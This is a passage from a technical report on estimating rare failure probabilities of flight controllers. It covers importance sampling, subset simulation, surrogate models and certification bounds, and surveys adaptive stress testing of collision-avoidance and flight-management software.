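4. Repeat until the kept runs are all failures, fit g one last time, and use it to estimate p.

The method is named after the measure of mismatch between g and the best possible distribution, which the fitting step minimises. If g is a normal curve with a fixed spread, fitting it only requires moving its centre to the weighted average of the kept runs. In the gust example, the centre starts at 0 and moves to about 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and 5.2. Tuning g takes four batches of 1,000 runs, and the estimate takes about 570 more.

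Ranking the runs requires a measure of how close each one came to failure, such as the distance between the wheels and the runway edge. If the simulator outputs only "landed safely" or "failed", the runs cannot be ranked until some of them fail.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Engineers write p as a product of conditional probabilities, each large enough to estimate with a modest number of runs:

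p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁)

F₁ is a mild version of the failure, each later event is a stricter one, and Fₘ is the failure itself.

For the gust, engineers first draw 1,000 values from f. The largest 100 exceed about 1.28, which becomes the first threshold. The program then makes a small random change to one of those 100 gusts and simulates the result. It keeps the new gust if it is still above 1.28 and otherwise repeats the old one. The rule for making the changes ensures that the resulting gusts occur in the same relative proportions as under f. The largest tenth of this new population exceeds about 2.33, which becomes the next threshold.

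The next four levels give thresholds of about 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. At the seventh level, about 29 percent of the gusts exceed 5, so the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.29, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The first level takes 1,000 runs, and each of the other six takes 900 because 100 gusts carry over from the level before. The total is 6,400 runs.

Those runs give a less accurate estimate than the other methods. The relative error would be about 24 percent if the runs were all independent, but it will be larger in practice because gusts descended from the same survivor resemble one another.

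| Method | Runs | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 3.5 × 10⁸ | 10% |
| Importance sampling, centred on 5 | 570 | 10% |
| Cross-entropy, then importance sampling | 4,570 | 10% |
| Subset simulation | 6,400 | At least 24% |

In exchange, engineers don't need to choose a family of distributions for g, which is hard when a flight has hundreds of random inputs. They still need a measure of closeness to failure.

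### Letting a cheap model choose the next run

When one run takes an hour, even 570 may be too many. Engineers can then fit a surrogate model to the completed runs and use it to choose the next one. A common type is the Gaussian process, which predicts the outcome in an untested condition from the outcomes in similar ones, along with a standard deviation that grows with distance from the nearest tested conditions.

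In the gust example, the surrogate only has to find the boundary at 5. If engineers know that 0 is safe and 8 is not, they can test 4, then 6, then 5, and keep halving the interval. Ten runs locate the boundary to within 0.008. Without further simulation, they can then use the normal curve to calculate p to within about 4 percent.

Real failure regions have more dimensions and irregular edges. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use three rules to choose new runs:

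- test where the surrogate is most uncertain
- test where it places the boundary between success and failure
- test where it predicts failure, choosing conditions in proportion to f

The first two rules initially favour conditions that are common under f, and this preference fades as the runs accumulate. The method works with pass-or-fail results. After the last run, engineers estimate p by importance sampling on the surrogate, which takes almost no computation to evaluate. Moss and colleagues report that the method gives more accurate estimates than other methods with orders of magnitude fewer runs. However, the time to fit the surrogate grows with the cube of the number of runs, and covering a space of ten or more parameters takes many runs.

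The final estimate also depends on the surrogate's accuracy between the tested points. A Gaussian process generally predicts similar outcomes for similar conditions, so if a network fails in a small region that no simulation run has tested, the surrogate will probably predict success there.

### A second failure region

Suppose the controller also fails when the gust is below −5, a strong gust in the opposite direction. The true failure probability doubles to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. Engineers who know only about the first region still draw gusts from the curve centred on 5. A gust below −5 is more than ten standard deviations from that centre and will occur about once in 10²³ runs. The engineers will get an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value, and will wrongly conclude from the variation in their weights that it is accurate to within 10 percent.

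The estimator is still unbiased, but only because, across all possible campaigns, one extremely high estimate balances a vast number of low ones. A run that landed below −5 would have a weight of at least 2 × 10¹⁶ and would push the estimated probability far above 1. When the error calculation includes such runs, reaching a 10 percent error would take about 10²⁵ runs, compared with 1.7 × 10⁸ for plain simulation.

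Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that this can happen well beyond that one example. They considered a controller that fails above γ or below −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3, with a sampler centred on γ. As γ increases, the true relative error grows exponentially. But unless the number of runs also grows exponentially, the estimate will almost certainly be close to the probability of failing above γ alone, and the error calculated from the sample will look moderate.

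Tuning g automatically does not remove the danger. The cross-entropy method finds both regions only if g can have two peaks and the tuning converges on both. In subset simulation, the survivors must reach every region. Suppose that upward gusts gradually reduce the safety margin, while downward gusts have no visible effect until the controller abruptly fails at −5. All the survivors at the first level will then be upward gusts, and every later gust will be generated from them. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn that standard diagnostics may not reveal such an error in either method.

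In principle, the remedy is to centre part of g on each region's dominating point, roughly the most probable failing condition in that region. For the two-sided gust, drawing half the runs from a curve centred on 5 and half from one centred on −5 gives the right answer with the same 570 runs. g must therefore reach every region that contributes to p, as well as increase the share of runs that fail.

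*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows how to find all the dominating points when a network's own output defines the failure. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they are made up of many flat pieces, so an optimisation program can search them exactly. The program finds the most probable failing input, excludes the half of the space on the far side of it, and repeats the search on the rest until it finds no more failures. This method could estimate a probability that depends on a single output, such as the chance that sensor noise makes a network's estimate exceed a limit. A closed-loop failure depends on hundreds of successive outputs and on the aircraft's response to them, so it usually lacks a structure simple enough to search this way.

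### What it costs to guarantee an estimate

For systems too complicated to search exactly, Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on p rather than p itself. Engineers collect runs by any method and train a neural network to separate safe conditions from failures. They set its threshold cautiously, so that the region it labels as failing contains every true failure. They then search that region for dominating points and draw samples around all of them. A poor classifier makes the bound too high, but the bound should not fall below p, apart from a small allowance for sampling error.

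This guarantee requires orthogonal monotonicity, which means that increasing any parameter of a condition that causes failure must not make it safe. The two-sided gust violates this requirement because raising the gust from −6 to 0 turns a failure into a success. Engineers could study upward and downward gusts separately, but only if they already suspected that both could cause failure. A learned controller might violate the requirement in a less obvious way. For example, it might handle violent gusts that were common in its training but mishandle moderate ones that were uncommon.

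*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski et al., 2026) presents a method that avoids assumptions about the shape of the failure region. The researchers start with conditions that a simplified model classifies as safe and look for failures among them in a more realistic model. They use a Gaussian process to estimate where failures are concentrated and draw a boundary around that area. They then take a share α of the test runs from inside the boundary and the rest from f. This combination, called a defensive mixture, limits every weight to at most 1/(1 − α). If α is one half, the largest possible weight is 2, so an unexpected failure cannot produce the enormous weights of the two-sided example.

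The cap on the weights allows them to prove an upper bound on p. With confidence 1 − β, p is no more than

p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)(1 − α))

where p̂ is the weighted estimate of p and V is the variance of the weighted results. The middle term shrinks if the sampler concentrates well on the failures, and the last one depends only on the number of runs and the settings.

Because of that last term, certifying very small probabilities takes many runs. With 95 percent confidence and α at one half, the term is about 17/n, so certifying 10⁻⁹ would take at least 17 billion runs. Under the 3/n rule, 3 billion plain runs without a failure would be enough. A tighter formula could reduce the 17 billion to about 6 billion, but no further without extra assumptions, because if the surrogate misses a failure region, only the half of the runs drawn from f can be relied on to find it. Importance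 sampling therefore saves runs only to the extent that engineers have some other reason to believe they know where the failures are.

The method does better when failures are common enough for plain simulation to find. As the number of runs, n, grows, the gap between the bound and the true value can shrink in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for plain simulation. Dietrich and colleagues observed roughly these rates in a test in which one car had to brake to avoid hitting another. They calculated which distances and speeds would be safe if the car braked at 8 m/s², then simulated it braking at only 3 m/s².

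Their other test involved a quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. The assurance company DNV, which employs one of the researchers, reports in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the bounds were again tighter than with the standard method.

### Approval of automatic landing

Regulators already accept statistical simulation for one flight-control function, automatic landing, which can bring an airliner down to the runway in fog. The European specification, CS-AWO, and the FAA's AC 120-28D cover matters such as where on the runway and how hard the aircraft touches down, and how rarely it may exceed the limits. In *Rare-Event Chance-Constrained Flight Control Optimization Using Surrogate-Based Subset Simulation*, Shi and Holzapfel (2020) cite CS-AWO and put the usual thresholds for flight-control failures between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

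Manufacturers simulate many landings, varying the wind, the aircraft's weight and the errors in the guidance signal. They then make far fewer real landings to check the simulation. The European rules require acceptable results when all the variables follow their expected distributions, and also when one of them stays at its worst permitted value while the others vary. The second requirement gives some protection if an airline encounters that worst value more often than the expected distribution implies.

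Certifying automatic landing systems by simulation is a useful but incomplete precedent for validating a learned controller. The official guidance supplies standard models of wind and turbulence, so applicants don't have to defend their own. The control laws are short formulas, and the touchdown point usually changes smoothly with the wind, so engineers can make a reasonable case for extrapolating from simulated landings to slightly worse ones. For a neural network, they would first have to show that its response is equally smooth.

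### Flight-control margins

Shi and Holzapfel, at the Technical University of Munich, applied subset simulation to a model of the Diamond DA42, a light twin-engined aircraft. The controller was conventional, with four gains. Three aerodynamic properties were uncertain, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 percent. One failure they studied was a gain margin below 6 decibels, meaning that roughly doubling the strength of the control response would make the loop unstable. They required the probability of this failure to be below 10⁻⁶.

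With 2,000 samples per level, subset simulation estimated the probability at 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ after 12,800 runs. Shi and Holzapfel then added a surrogate to screen the candidates at each level, so the full model evaluated only the most promising ones. This gave 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ after 1,536 runs. The two estimates agree within their errors of about 26 to 52 percent. To be cautious, the researchers required the estimate plus three standard errors to stay below the limit. Even with the largest error, this sum is 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ for the surrogate method.

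Their estimate for a second stability margin was below 10⁻¹⁰. An estimate this small depends heavily on the normal distribution being accurate more than six standard deviations from its mean, which no set of aerodynamic measurements could confirm. The model was also linear, so it did not include a stall.

Holzapfel's group has used the same technique, subset simulation, with airline flight data to study runway overruns. Recorded flights give the distributions of contributing factors, such as landing speed, touchdown point and the start of braking, and a physical model of the landing combines them. Subset simulation can then estimate the probability of an overrun even if no recorded flight overran the runway. Gaps in the flight data still affect the estimate, which depends most on the tails of the fitted distributions.

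### Encounters between aircraft

Collision avoidance has the most developed models of an operating distribution. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes how researchers built them from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The researchers picked out the encounters between aircraft and fitted two statistical networks to them. The first gives the probabilities of different starting situations and preserves the links between variables, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. The second gives the probabilities of each aircraft's next movement. Engineers can generate any number of new encounters with realistic statistics by sampling a starting situation from the first network and then sampling each successive movement from the second.

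A simulated encounter counts as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. Because near mid-air collisions are rare, engineers use importance sampling to generate more of the dangerous encounters, and may tune it with the cross-entropy method. A related technique, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely failure instead of estimating the total probability of failure.

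The main result is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In simulations of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners today, the ratio is about 1/8 if one aircraft has it and 1/62 if both do and their crews follow its advice. Unlike a probability per flight hour, the ratio stays the same if the model overstates the number of encounters by half, because the error affects both probabilities equally. An error in the mix of encounters can still change the ratio, because the system may handle some kinds much better than others.

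The simulation also has to model how crews behave. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted the advice from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. Katz and colleagues count TCAS's fixed assumptions about behaviour among the factors in the collision. A model in which every pilot follows TCAS's advice would never generate this accident.

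The team developing ACAS Xa, the intended replacement for TCAS, flew 279 scripted encounters and used the results to update and check its simulation tools. That is far too few encounters to measure a collision rate. For new kinds of aircraft, there may not be enough flight tracks to model how they will fly, in which case researchers have to rely on expert judgement.

### A learned runway detector

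*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) applies Bayesian safety validation, a method developed by Moss and colleagues, to a network that finds the runway in camera images. The American company Xwing was developing the network for an autonomous cargo aircraft and using the method to supplement its certification work with the FAA. Other software estimates the aircraft's position from the network's output and checks it for consistency, so missing a runway does not necessarily endanger the aircraft.

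For the demonstration, the researchers varied only the distance to the runway and the angle of the approach path. They assumed that the angle was normally distributed, with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, and that the distance ranged from 0 to 4 nautical miles, with short distances more likely. In each simulated image, the network either detected the runway or missed it. After 33 rounds, the estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times the required 10⁻⁴ per approach. The researchers deliberately stopped early to show what an applicant could do after a bad result.

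One option was to use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it performed well enough to meet the requirement. Another was to give the developers a general description of the failures so they could improve the network, but withhold the failed test images because they might train the network to memorise them. The researchers also suggested flying the test points the algorithm chose, to check both the simulator and the predicted boundary.

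The estimate is only loosely comparable with the requirement, because choosing a distance at random gives the probability that the detector misses the runway at one moment of an approach. A real approach passes through the whole range of distances, and errors at successive moments are related. If the detector always failed in one short stretch, the probability per moment could be small even though every approach included a failure. To get a probability per approach, engineers would have to simulate whole approaches and define how long a missed detection must last to count as a failure.

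### The effect of the assumed distribution

All these methods estimate p for the f that engineers put in. If f is wrong, more runs produce a more precise wrong answer, and very small probabilities are extremely sensitive to f. Suppose that the controller in the original gust example still fails only above 5, but the true standard deviation of the gusts differs slightly from 1:

| Standard deviation of gusts | Failure probability | Compared with a standard deviation of 1 |
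|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 21 times lower |
| 0.95 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 times lower |
| 1.00 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | Same |
| 1.05 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 times higher |
| 1.10 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 times higher |
| 1.20 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 54 times higher |

A 1 percent error in the standard deviation changes p by roughly 30 percent. To match the simulation's 10 percent error, engineers would need to know the standard deviation to within about 0.4 percent, which takes about 34,000 independent gust measurements. Collecting these is harder than running the 570 simulations.

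The shape of the curve can matter even more. Suppose that one gust in 1,000 comes from a storm, where the standard deviation is 3. The standard deviation of all gusts rises only from 1 to 1.004. A record of 10,000 gusts would contain about ten from storms, and probably none of those would exceed 5. A record of the same size from airline flights would probably contain fewer storm gusts, because crews avoid storms. But the storm gusts raise the failure probability to 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, almost 170 times the original figure.

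With importance sampling, engineers can test another gust distribution f without simulating more flights. They only have to recalculate the weights, provided that the existing runs include the gusts that matter under the new f. The 570 runs centred on 5 estimate p as accurately for a standard deviation of 1.1 as for 1. Engineers can therefore report p for every distribution consistent with their measurements, instead of for a single best guess. If those measurements cannot rule out that one gust in 1,000 comes from a storm, the reported range for this controller must extend to 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, and only better data on storms can narrow it.

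## Building and searching for dangerous test scenarios

Rare-event simulation can estimate how often a controller fails in a dangerous condition, but someone has to identify that condition first. Engineers can build test scenarios from hazards they know about from certification guidance, incidents and accidents. They can also use a program to search a simulator for conditions that make the controller fail. Both methods can expose weaknesses that ordinary testing would miss, but they do not measure how often those weaknesses will cause failures in service.

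### A test plan built from known hazards

*Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems* (Goupil, 2026), an Airbus plan for the EASA research project NADIR, shows in detail how engineers choose scenarios from known hazards. The project studies monitors that check sensor readings of angle of attack, the two air pressures that give airspeed, and altitude. The monitors are meant to detect several sensors failing together in a consistent way, which comparing sensors can miss because two false readings that agree will outvote a correct one. Some of the monitors may learn from data, while others may use the equations of flight. The plan contains no test results, and a monitor does not fly the aircraft, but many of the scenarios would also suit a learned controller.

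No scenario in the plan includes a sensor fault, and a monitor passes if it raises no false alarm. A monitor that never raised an alarm would therefore pass every scenario, so engineers also need tests with faulty sensors.

The first tests replay recorded test flights. Goupil selects flights in or near a stall, flights with steady sideslip (air meeting the nose from one side), and at least one flight in air that differs greatly from the standard atmosphere. In such air, the altitude calculated from pressure can differ from the satellite navigation altitude. Engineers also edit some calm recordings so that a spoiler, a panel that reduces lift, appears fully deflected when it had not moved. Replay is a fair test here because the monitor's output does not affect the aircraft.

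The next tests run in an Airbus simulator. In one, the pilot's stick is pulled fully back after ten seconds of level flight, held for ten seconds and released. Another does the same with the stick pushed fully forward. A third makes two small steps, and a fourth takes the aircraft from 1.3 times its stall speed to its maximum speed and back at about one knot per second. Engineers repeat these manoeuvres with different weights, centres of gravity, flap settings and altitudes.

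The simulator then applies the following winds:

| Case | Strength | How it builds up |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal shear 1 | 90 knots | Over 190 seconds |
| Horizontal shear 2 | 125 knots | Over 380 seconds |
| Horizontal shear 3 | 180 knots | Over 760 seconds |
| Vertical shear centred on 40,000 feet | 133 knots | Over 3,000 feet of height |
| Vertical shear centred on 45,000 feet | 296 knots | Over 5,000 feet of height |
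| Vertical gust | 10 knots | Over 2 seconds, for a 10-second gust |
| Headwind or tailwind gust | 30 knots | Over 2 seconds, for a 5-second gust |

The shears come from EASA guidance on an airliner's design dive speed, a speed limit used in designing its structure. (The strength of each vertical shear is the specified change per foot multiplied by the height.) The shears are severe but gradual. The 30-knot gust builds at 15 knots per second, more than 30 times as fast as the steepest horizontal shear. At an airspeed of 450 knots, the vertical gust changes the angle of attack by about 1.3 degrees, a larger effect than its speed might suggest.

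Goupil adds four wind profiles that Airbus reconstructed from events in airline service. In the first, a strong tailwind and a downdraught raised the angle of attack during a descent until the aircraft's automatic protection activated. The second covers 90 seconds of severe turbulence during a descent. The third covers three or four seconds in a cloud, where updraughts and downdraughts injured cabin crew. The fourth covers turbulence in cruise at 30,000 feet. These profiles preserve the order and timing of real gusts, which the summary reports from airliners omit.

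A final test is a long, steady cruise, run once for each design. It checks whether the monitor's internal values drift or reach a limit, which a short violent manoeuvre might not reveal.

Passing the plan would show that a monitor tolerates these particular disturbances. Goupil says the wind scenarios provide initial qualitative feedback and are not exhaustive. Even if the four reconstructed winds were a random sample of severe events, passing all four would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a false-alarm rate as high as 53 percent in such events. The plan's gusts all occur in cruise, and its reconstructed events occur in cruise or descent, so a landing controller would need additional scenarios near the ground.

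### Combining hazards from accidents

Accidents often involve several hazards, and their order matters. A controller might cope with wind shear or a jammed elevator, but not with an elevator that jams during the recovery from wind shear. *Validation of Safety-Critical Systems for Aircraft Loss-of-Control Prevention and Recovery*, by Belcastro at NASA, used accident records to choose which combinations to test. It started from an earlier analysis of 126 loss-of-control accidents over 30 years, which listed the contributing factors in each accident in order and yielded 52 distinct sequences. Seven broader sequences represented 112 of the accidents, and 96 of those 112 involved at least two hazards. Tests that introduce one hazard at a time would therefore miss most of the accident patterns.

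Belcastro defined 20 hazards in four groups: problems with the aircraft, inappropriate crew responses, external hazards such as wind shear and ice, and upsets such as a stall. Arranging one to four of these in every possible order would give 123,520 sequences. Belcastro used the accident sequences and ten possible future risks to reduce these to 60 scenarios. In one, ice changes how the aircraft handles, the airspeed readings become erratic, and then the aircraft stalls. In another, the aircraft meets wind shear, part of its control system fails, and then the aircraft stalls.

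Each scenario covers many tests. The scenario for reduced control effectiveness has four levels of loss and three phases of flight, which makes 12 combinations. Another scenario combines engine failure with bad weather. It includes one or two failed engines, four levels of thrust loss, three phases of flight, three levels of turbulence, and day or night. That makes 144 combinations before engineers add different wind shears or wake vortices, the swirling air behind other aircraft.

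The 60 scenarios cover 115 of the 126 accidents and nine of the ten future risks. High coverage of the accidents is unsurprising, since the scenarios were drawn from them. A stricter check would build scenarios from accidents before a certain year and count how many later accidents they cover. *Preliminary Analysis of Aircraft Loss of Control Accidents* (Belcastro, Foster and colleagues, 2014) examines accidents and incidents over a 15-year period and could provide newer material for this check.

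A hazard list based on accident records might suit a learned controller poorly, even if it predicted future accidents well, because the records contain conditions that human crews and conventional automation failed to handle. Seven of Belcastro's 20 hazards are crew problems, such as fatigue and spatial disorientation, which matter less for a drone that flies itself. A neural network might fail in a moderate gust at an unusual weight because its training contained few similar cases. A human crew might handle that combination without difficulty, so it would not appear in accident records.

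### Searching for the most likely failure

A search program can try combinations of conditions that no engineer has listed. In adaptive stress testing, a search agent chooses the disturbances in a simulator, such as the wind or the movements of other aircraft, and learns which choices make the system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain that the agent needs a stricter goal than failure alone, because a sufficiently extreme disturbance can make almost any system fail. For example, no self-driving car can avoid an oncoming driver who swerves into its lane at the last moment. The agent therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

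Let s_t be the state of the simulation at step t, x_t the disturbance at that step, and p(x_t | s_t) the probability density of that disturbance under the operating distribution. The objective is to

maximise Σ log p(x_t | s_t), subject to the simulation ending in failure

Maximising this sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product of the densities. Reinforcement learning works with rewards, so Lee and colleagues turn the objective into three of them:

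- at each step, the agent receives log p(x_t | s_t), so unlikely disturbances cost more
- if the run ends in failure, it receives a constant R_E of zero or more
- if the run ends safely, it loses d, the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failure

If the gap between the last two rewards is large enough, the agent does best by first reaching a failure and then making the path to it more likely. The miss distance guides the agent toward a failure by distinguishing a near miss from a safe flight. Without it, the agent has no guidance until it happens to cause a failure. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes a variant with a fixed penalty for every run that does not fail and an optional term to rank those runs.

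Suppose ten independent gusts push an aircraft sideways during landing, each following a standard normal distribution, and the aircraft leaves the runway if they add up to 15 or more. One gust of 15 with nine calm intervals would cause a failure, but so would ten gusts of 1.5, which are about 10⁴⁴ times as likely. The agent should therefore converge on a series of moderate gusts, which engineers might overlook if they tested only strong ones.

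The density of this path differs from the failure probability. In the example, the density is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, while the probability that the gusts add up to more than 15 is about 10⁻⁶. The density also depends on the units, so measuring the gusts in a unit half the size would divide it by 1,024 without changing the risk. Engineers can use densities to rank paths of the same length from the same starting conditions, and use the most likely path to decide where to centre importance sampling.

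Lee and colleagues search with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried. At each branch it usually picks the disturbance with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n)

where Q is the average total reward after that choice, N is the number of visits to the branch, n is the number of times the search has made that choice there, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term favours choices that it has rarely tried. From time to time the search adds a new disturbance to the branch. When it reaches a point outside the tree, it finishes the run with random disturbances and updates the averages along the path.

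The search does not require access to the internals of the controller or the simulator. In Lee and colleagues' study, the FAA supplied the collision-avoidance software as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. The agent controlled the simulation by choosing seeds for the simulator's random-number generator, and it returned to an earlier point by replaying the seeds that had led to it. The simulator still had to report the probability density of each disturbance, the miss distance and whether a failure had occurred. Other learning algorithms can replace tree search. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) mentions deep reinforcement learning and go-explore.

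### Searching for the smallest safety margin

Falsification is an older kind of search that looks for the worst failure instead of the most likely one. Engineers define a safety margin that is positive when the aircraft meets its limits and negative when it breaks them. An optimisation program then changes the disturbances to make the margin as small as possible. For a landing with a maximum descent rate of 10 feet per second and a maximum distance of 30 feet from the centreline, the margin could be the smaller of

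1 − (descent rate / 10) and 1 − (distance from centreline / 30)

Dividing by the limits puts both measurements on the same scale. Otherwise, a change of one foot per second would count the same as a change of one foot.

In the example with ten gusts, suppose engineers allow gusts of up to 3 in either direction. Falsification would push all ten to 3, for a total of 30. This failure is far worse than the one from ten gusts of 1.5, but about 5 × 10¹⁴ times less likely. If engineers stopped the search at the first negative margin, they would find a milder failure, but not necessarily a likely one.

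Falsification needs only limits on the disturbances, not their probabilities, so it suits conditions whose frequency nobody has measured, such as combinations of faults in a new sensor. If the limits come from the ODD, a failure shows that the controller can break a safety limit in conditions where it is supposed to work. Adaptive stress testing is more useful for deciding which failure to fix first, if the disturbance probabilities are reasonably accurate.

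### Failures in collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. The agent controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the pilots always followed advisories, five seconds after the first and three seconds after later ones.

The search ran 2,000 iterations from each of 100 starting positions for two aircraft, drawn from an encounter model. It found a near mid-air collision from 18 of them, while ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none. In one of the 18 encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude while the first pilot was still reacting to an advisory. The pilot then started climbing from below the other aircraft instead of above it, and a subsequent reversal came too late.

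The 18 percent means that, from 18 of the starting positions, some sequence of pilot actions defeated the system. It is not a failure rate. In almost six million random encounters from the same model, a later version of the system had a near mid-air collision rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, about a thousand times lower than 18 percent.

Some of those sequences were unlikely even compared with the others the search found. In several, a pilot flew hard against an advisory during the reaction time, or suddenly climbed or dived towards a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues think the sudden manoeuvres are rarer than their model implies, because the real system warns pilots about nearby traffic before it issues an advisory, and the simulator left out the effect of those warnings. Issuing advisories earlier could reduce these failures but would cause more unnecessary alerts.

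A search of three-aircraft encounters using ACAS X found near mid-air collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. One group of failures occurred because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. In rare cases, each of the three aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction and closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The development team already knew about this weakness and was working on it, so the result is a useful check that the search method can find real design problems without being directed to them.

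Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but TCAS did not. They ran a simulator for each system, using the same random seeds, and rewarded the agent for causing a failure under ACAS X but not under TCAS. From each of 2,700 starting positions, they kept the ten best paths. Of the 27,000 paths, 28 contained near mid-air collisions under ACAS X, from ten starting positions. The reverse search found 39 near mid-air collisions under TCAS, from 22 starting positions. ACAS X also did better in random simulations, which makes the result more believable, but the number of failures a search finds does not itself measure risk.

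This differential search could be particularly useful for learned controllers, because retraining may raise a network's average score even if the new version fails in conditions that the old one handled. Engineers can search for those conditions before replacing the old version.

### Failures in a flight-management system

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of software that calculates an airliner's path from a list of waypoints, dividing it into straight lines and arcs. The software was still in development and had no learned components. The researchers counted a failure if the stated length of an arc differed by more than 10 feet from the length calculated from its angle and radius.

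They generated routes from San Francisco to Los Angeles with randomly placed waypoints and winds, and gave each method 5,000 runs:

| Method | Failures | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from the navigation database | 0 | None |
| Random simulation | 5 | Run 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | Run 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | Run 61 |

The 4,394 failures came from a smaller number of faults, because once the search found a failure, it kept producing variations of it to make it more likely and more severe. Many failures occurred when the same waypoint appeared twice in a row. Others, which only adaptive stress testing found, involved waypoints close together but not identical. In one case, the waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the predicted arc continued for about 3 nautical miles past its intended end.

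Testing published routes had therefore missed a real weakness, but the random routes only approximated real ones, so the result can't be used to estimate how often airliners would meet it. Moss and colleagues also report that the search found likelier failures than random simulation did, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret because they define relative likelihood as a ratio of two logarithms. They note that the effect on a flight remains unknown until engineers run these failures through the whole flight-management system, including the guidance and the aircraft's response.

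### Disturbing camera images

For a controller that uses a camera, the search agent can disturb the images instead of the wind. Testing each image separately would miss how errors build up in the feedback loop. Suppose a taxiing aircraft corrects a tenth of its estimated distance from the centreline after each image. If a disturbance shifts one estimate by 12 metres, the aircraft moves 1.2 metres off the line and then returns. If it shifts 20 consecutive estimates by 12 metres in the same direction, the aircraft ends up about 10.5 metres off.

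An image has thousands of pixels, so the agent cannot practically learn the effect of changing each one. One solution is to analyze the network and calculate exactly how far a limited change to the image can move the network's estimate. The agent then only has to choose the size of the change at each step. This could find a failure in a system like TaxiNet that single-image tests would miss.

Assigning probabilities to the images is difficult. Treating each pixel's change as independent noise makes the calculation easy, but glare, shadows and dirt on a lens affect many neighbouring pixels together. The most likely failure under independent noise may therefore never appear on a runway, while a long shadow that causes the same steering error could be common. A better search would vary the sun's position, the shadows and the dirt directly, in a simulator that can render them.

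### Starting from a real flight

Engineers can also start with a real flight and gradually make it harder. For a drone, they use the flight log to set up a simulation with the same route and obstacles, then adjust it until the simulated path closely matches the recorded one. A program then moves or resizes an obstacle, reruns the flight, and keeps the change if the drone comes closer to a collision. It repeats this until the drone hits something or it runs out of attempts. Because small timing differences can alter a flight, each promising scenario needs several runs.

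Scenarios made by altering a recorded flight have a realistic starting point, and engineers can compare at least one simulated flight with a real one. A failure close to the original flight, such as a collision after an obstacle moves by half a metre, is more convincing than one in an entirely artificial scene. But the simulator has been compared with the log only for the original flight, and their agreement becomes weaker evidence as the scenario changes. Gaps in the logs also carry over to the tests. If every recorded flight took place in light wind, moving obstacles will not test the drone in a storm.

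The four Airbus wind profiles could serve as starting points in the same way. Engineers could strengthen the gusts by 10 percent at a time, or move them closer to the flare in a landing test, and note where the controller first fails. They would have to check each new profile with a weather expert, because doubling a real wind may produce one that cannot occur.

### Sampling many different failures

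A search for the single most likely failure can leave other weaknesses undiscovered. If a controller fails in strong gusts from either side, the search may find the failures on one side and spend the rest of its runs refining them. Newer generative methods try to produce a varied sample of failures instead. Their target is the distribution of operating conditions given that the controller fails, which is also the ideal distribution for importance sampling:

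f(x | failure) = 1[failure at x] f(x) / p

Dividing by p makes the probabilities add up to 1. If gusts from the left and right were equally dangerous, about half of a perfect sampler's results would come from each side.

One approach uses a diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for generating images. The network learns to gradually turn random noise into realistic sequences of disturbances. Engineers simulate many sequences, record the safety margin of each, and train the network to generate sequences with a requested margin. They then request smaller margins, simulate the results and train again, until many of the sequences cause failures. They still have to simulate every generated sequence, because it may not have the margin they requested.

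The samples can also differ a lot from the most likely failure. In the example with ten gusts, the most likely failure is ten equal gusts of 1.5. In a typical failure, the gusts are uneven. They average about 1.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.95, and about one gust in 20 blows in the opposite direction. A controller retrained to withstand ten equal gusts might still fail in many of these uneven sequences.

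Like the cross-entropy method, a generative model can miss a failure region if its early samples show no sign of it. A varied set of samples therefore doesn't show that the model has found every kind of failure. The samples also don't give the failure probability p, because p cancels out when the sampler compares one failure with another. Engineers can use the samples to design an importance-sampling estimate of p, but they should also draw some runs from f in case the model has missed a failure region.

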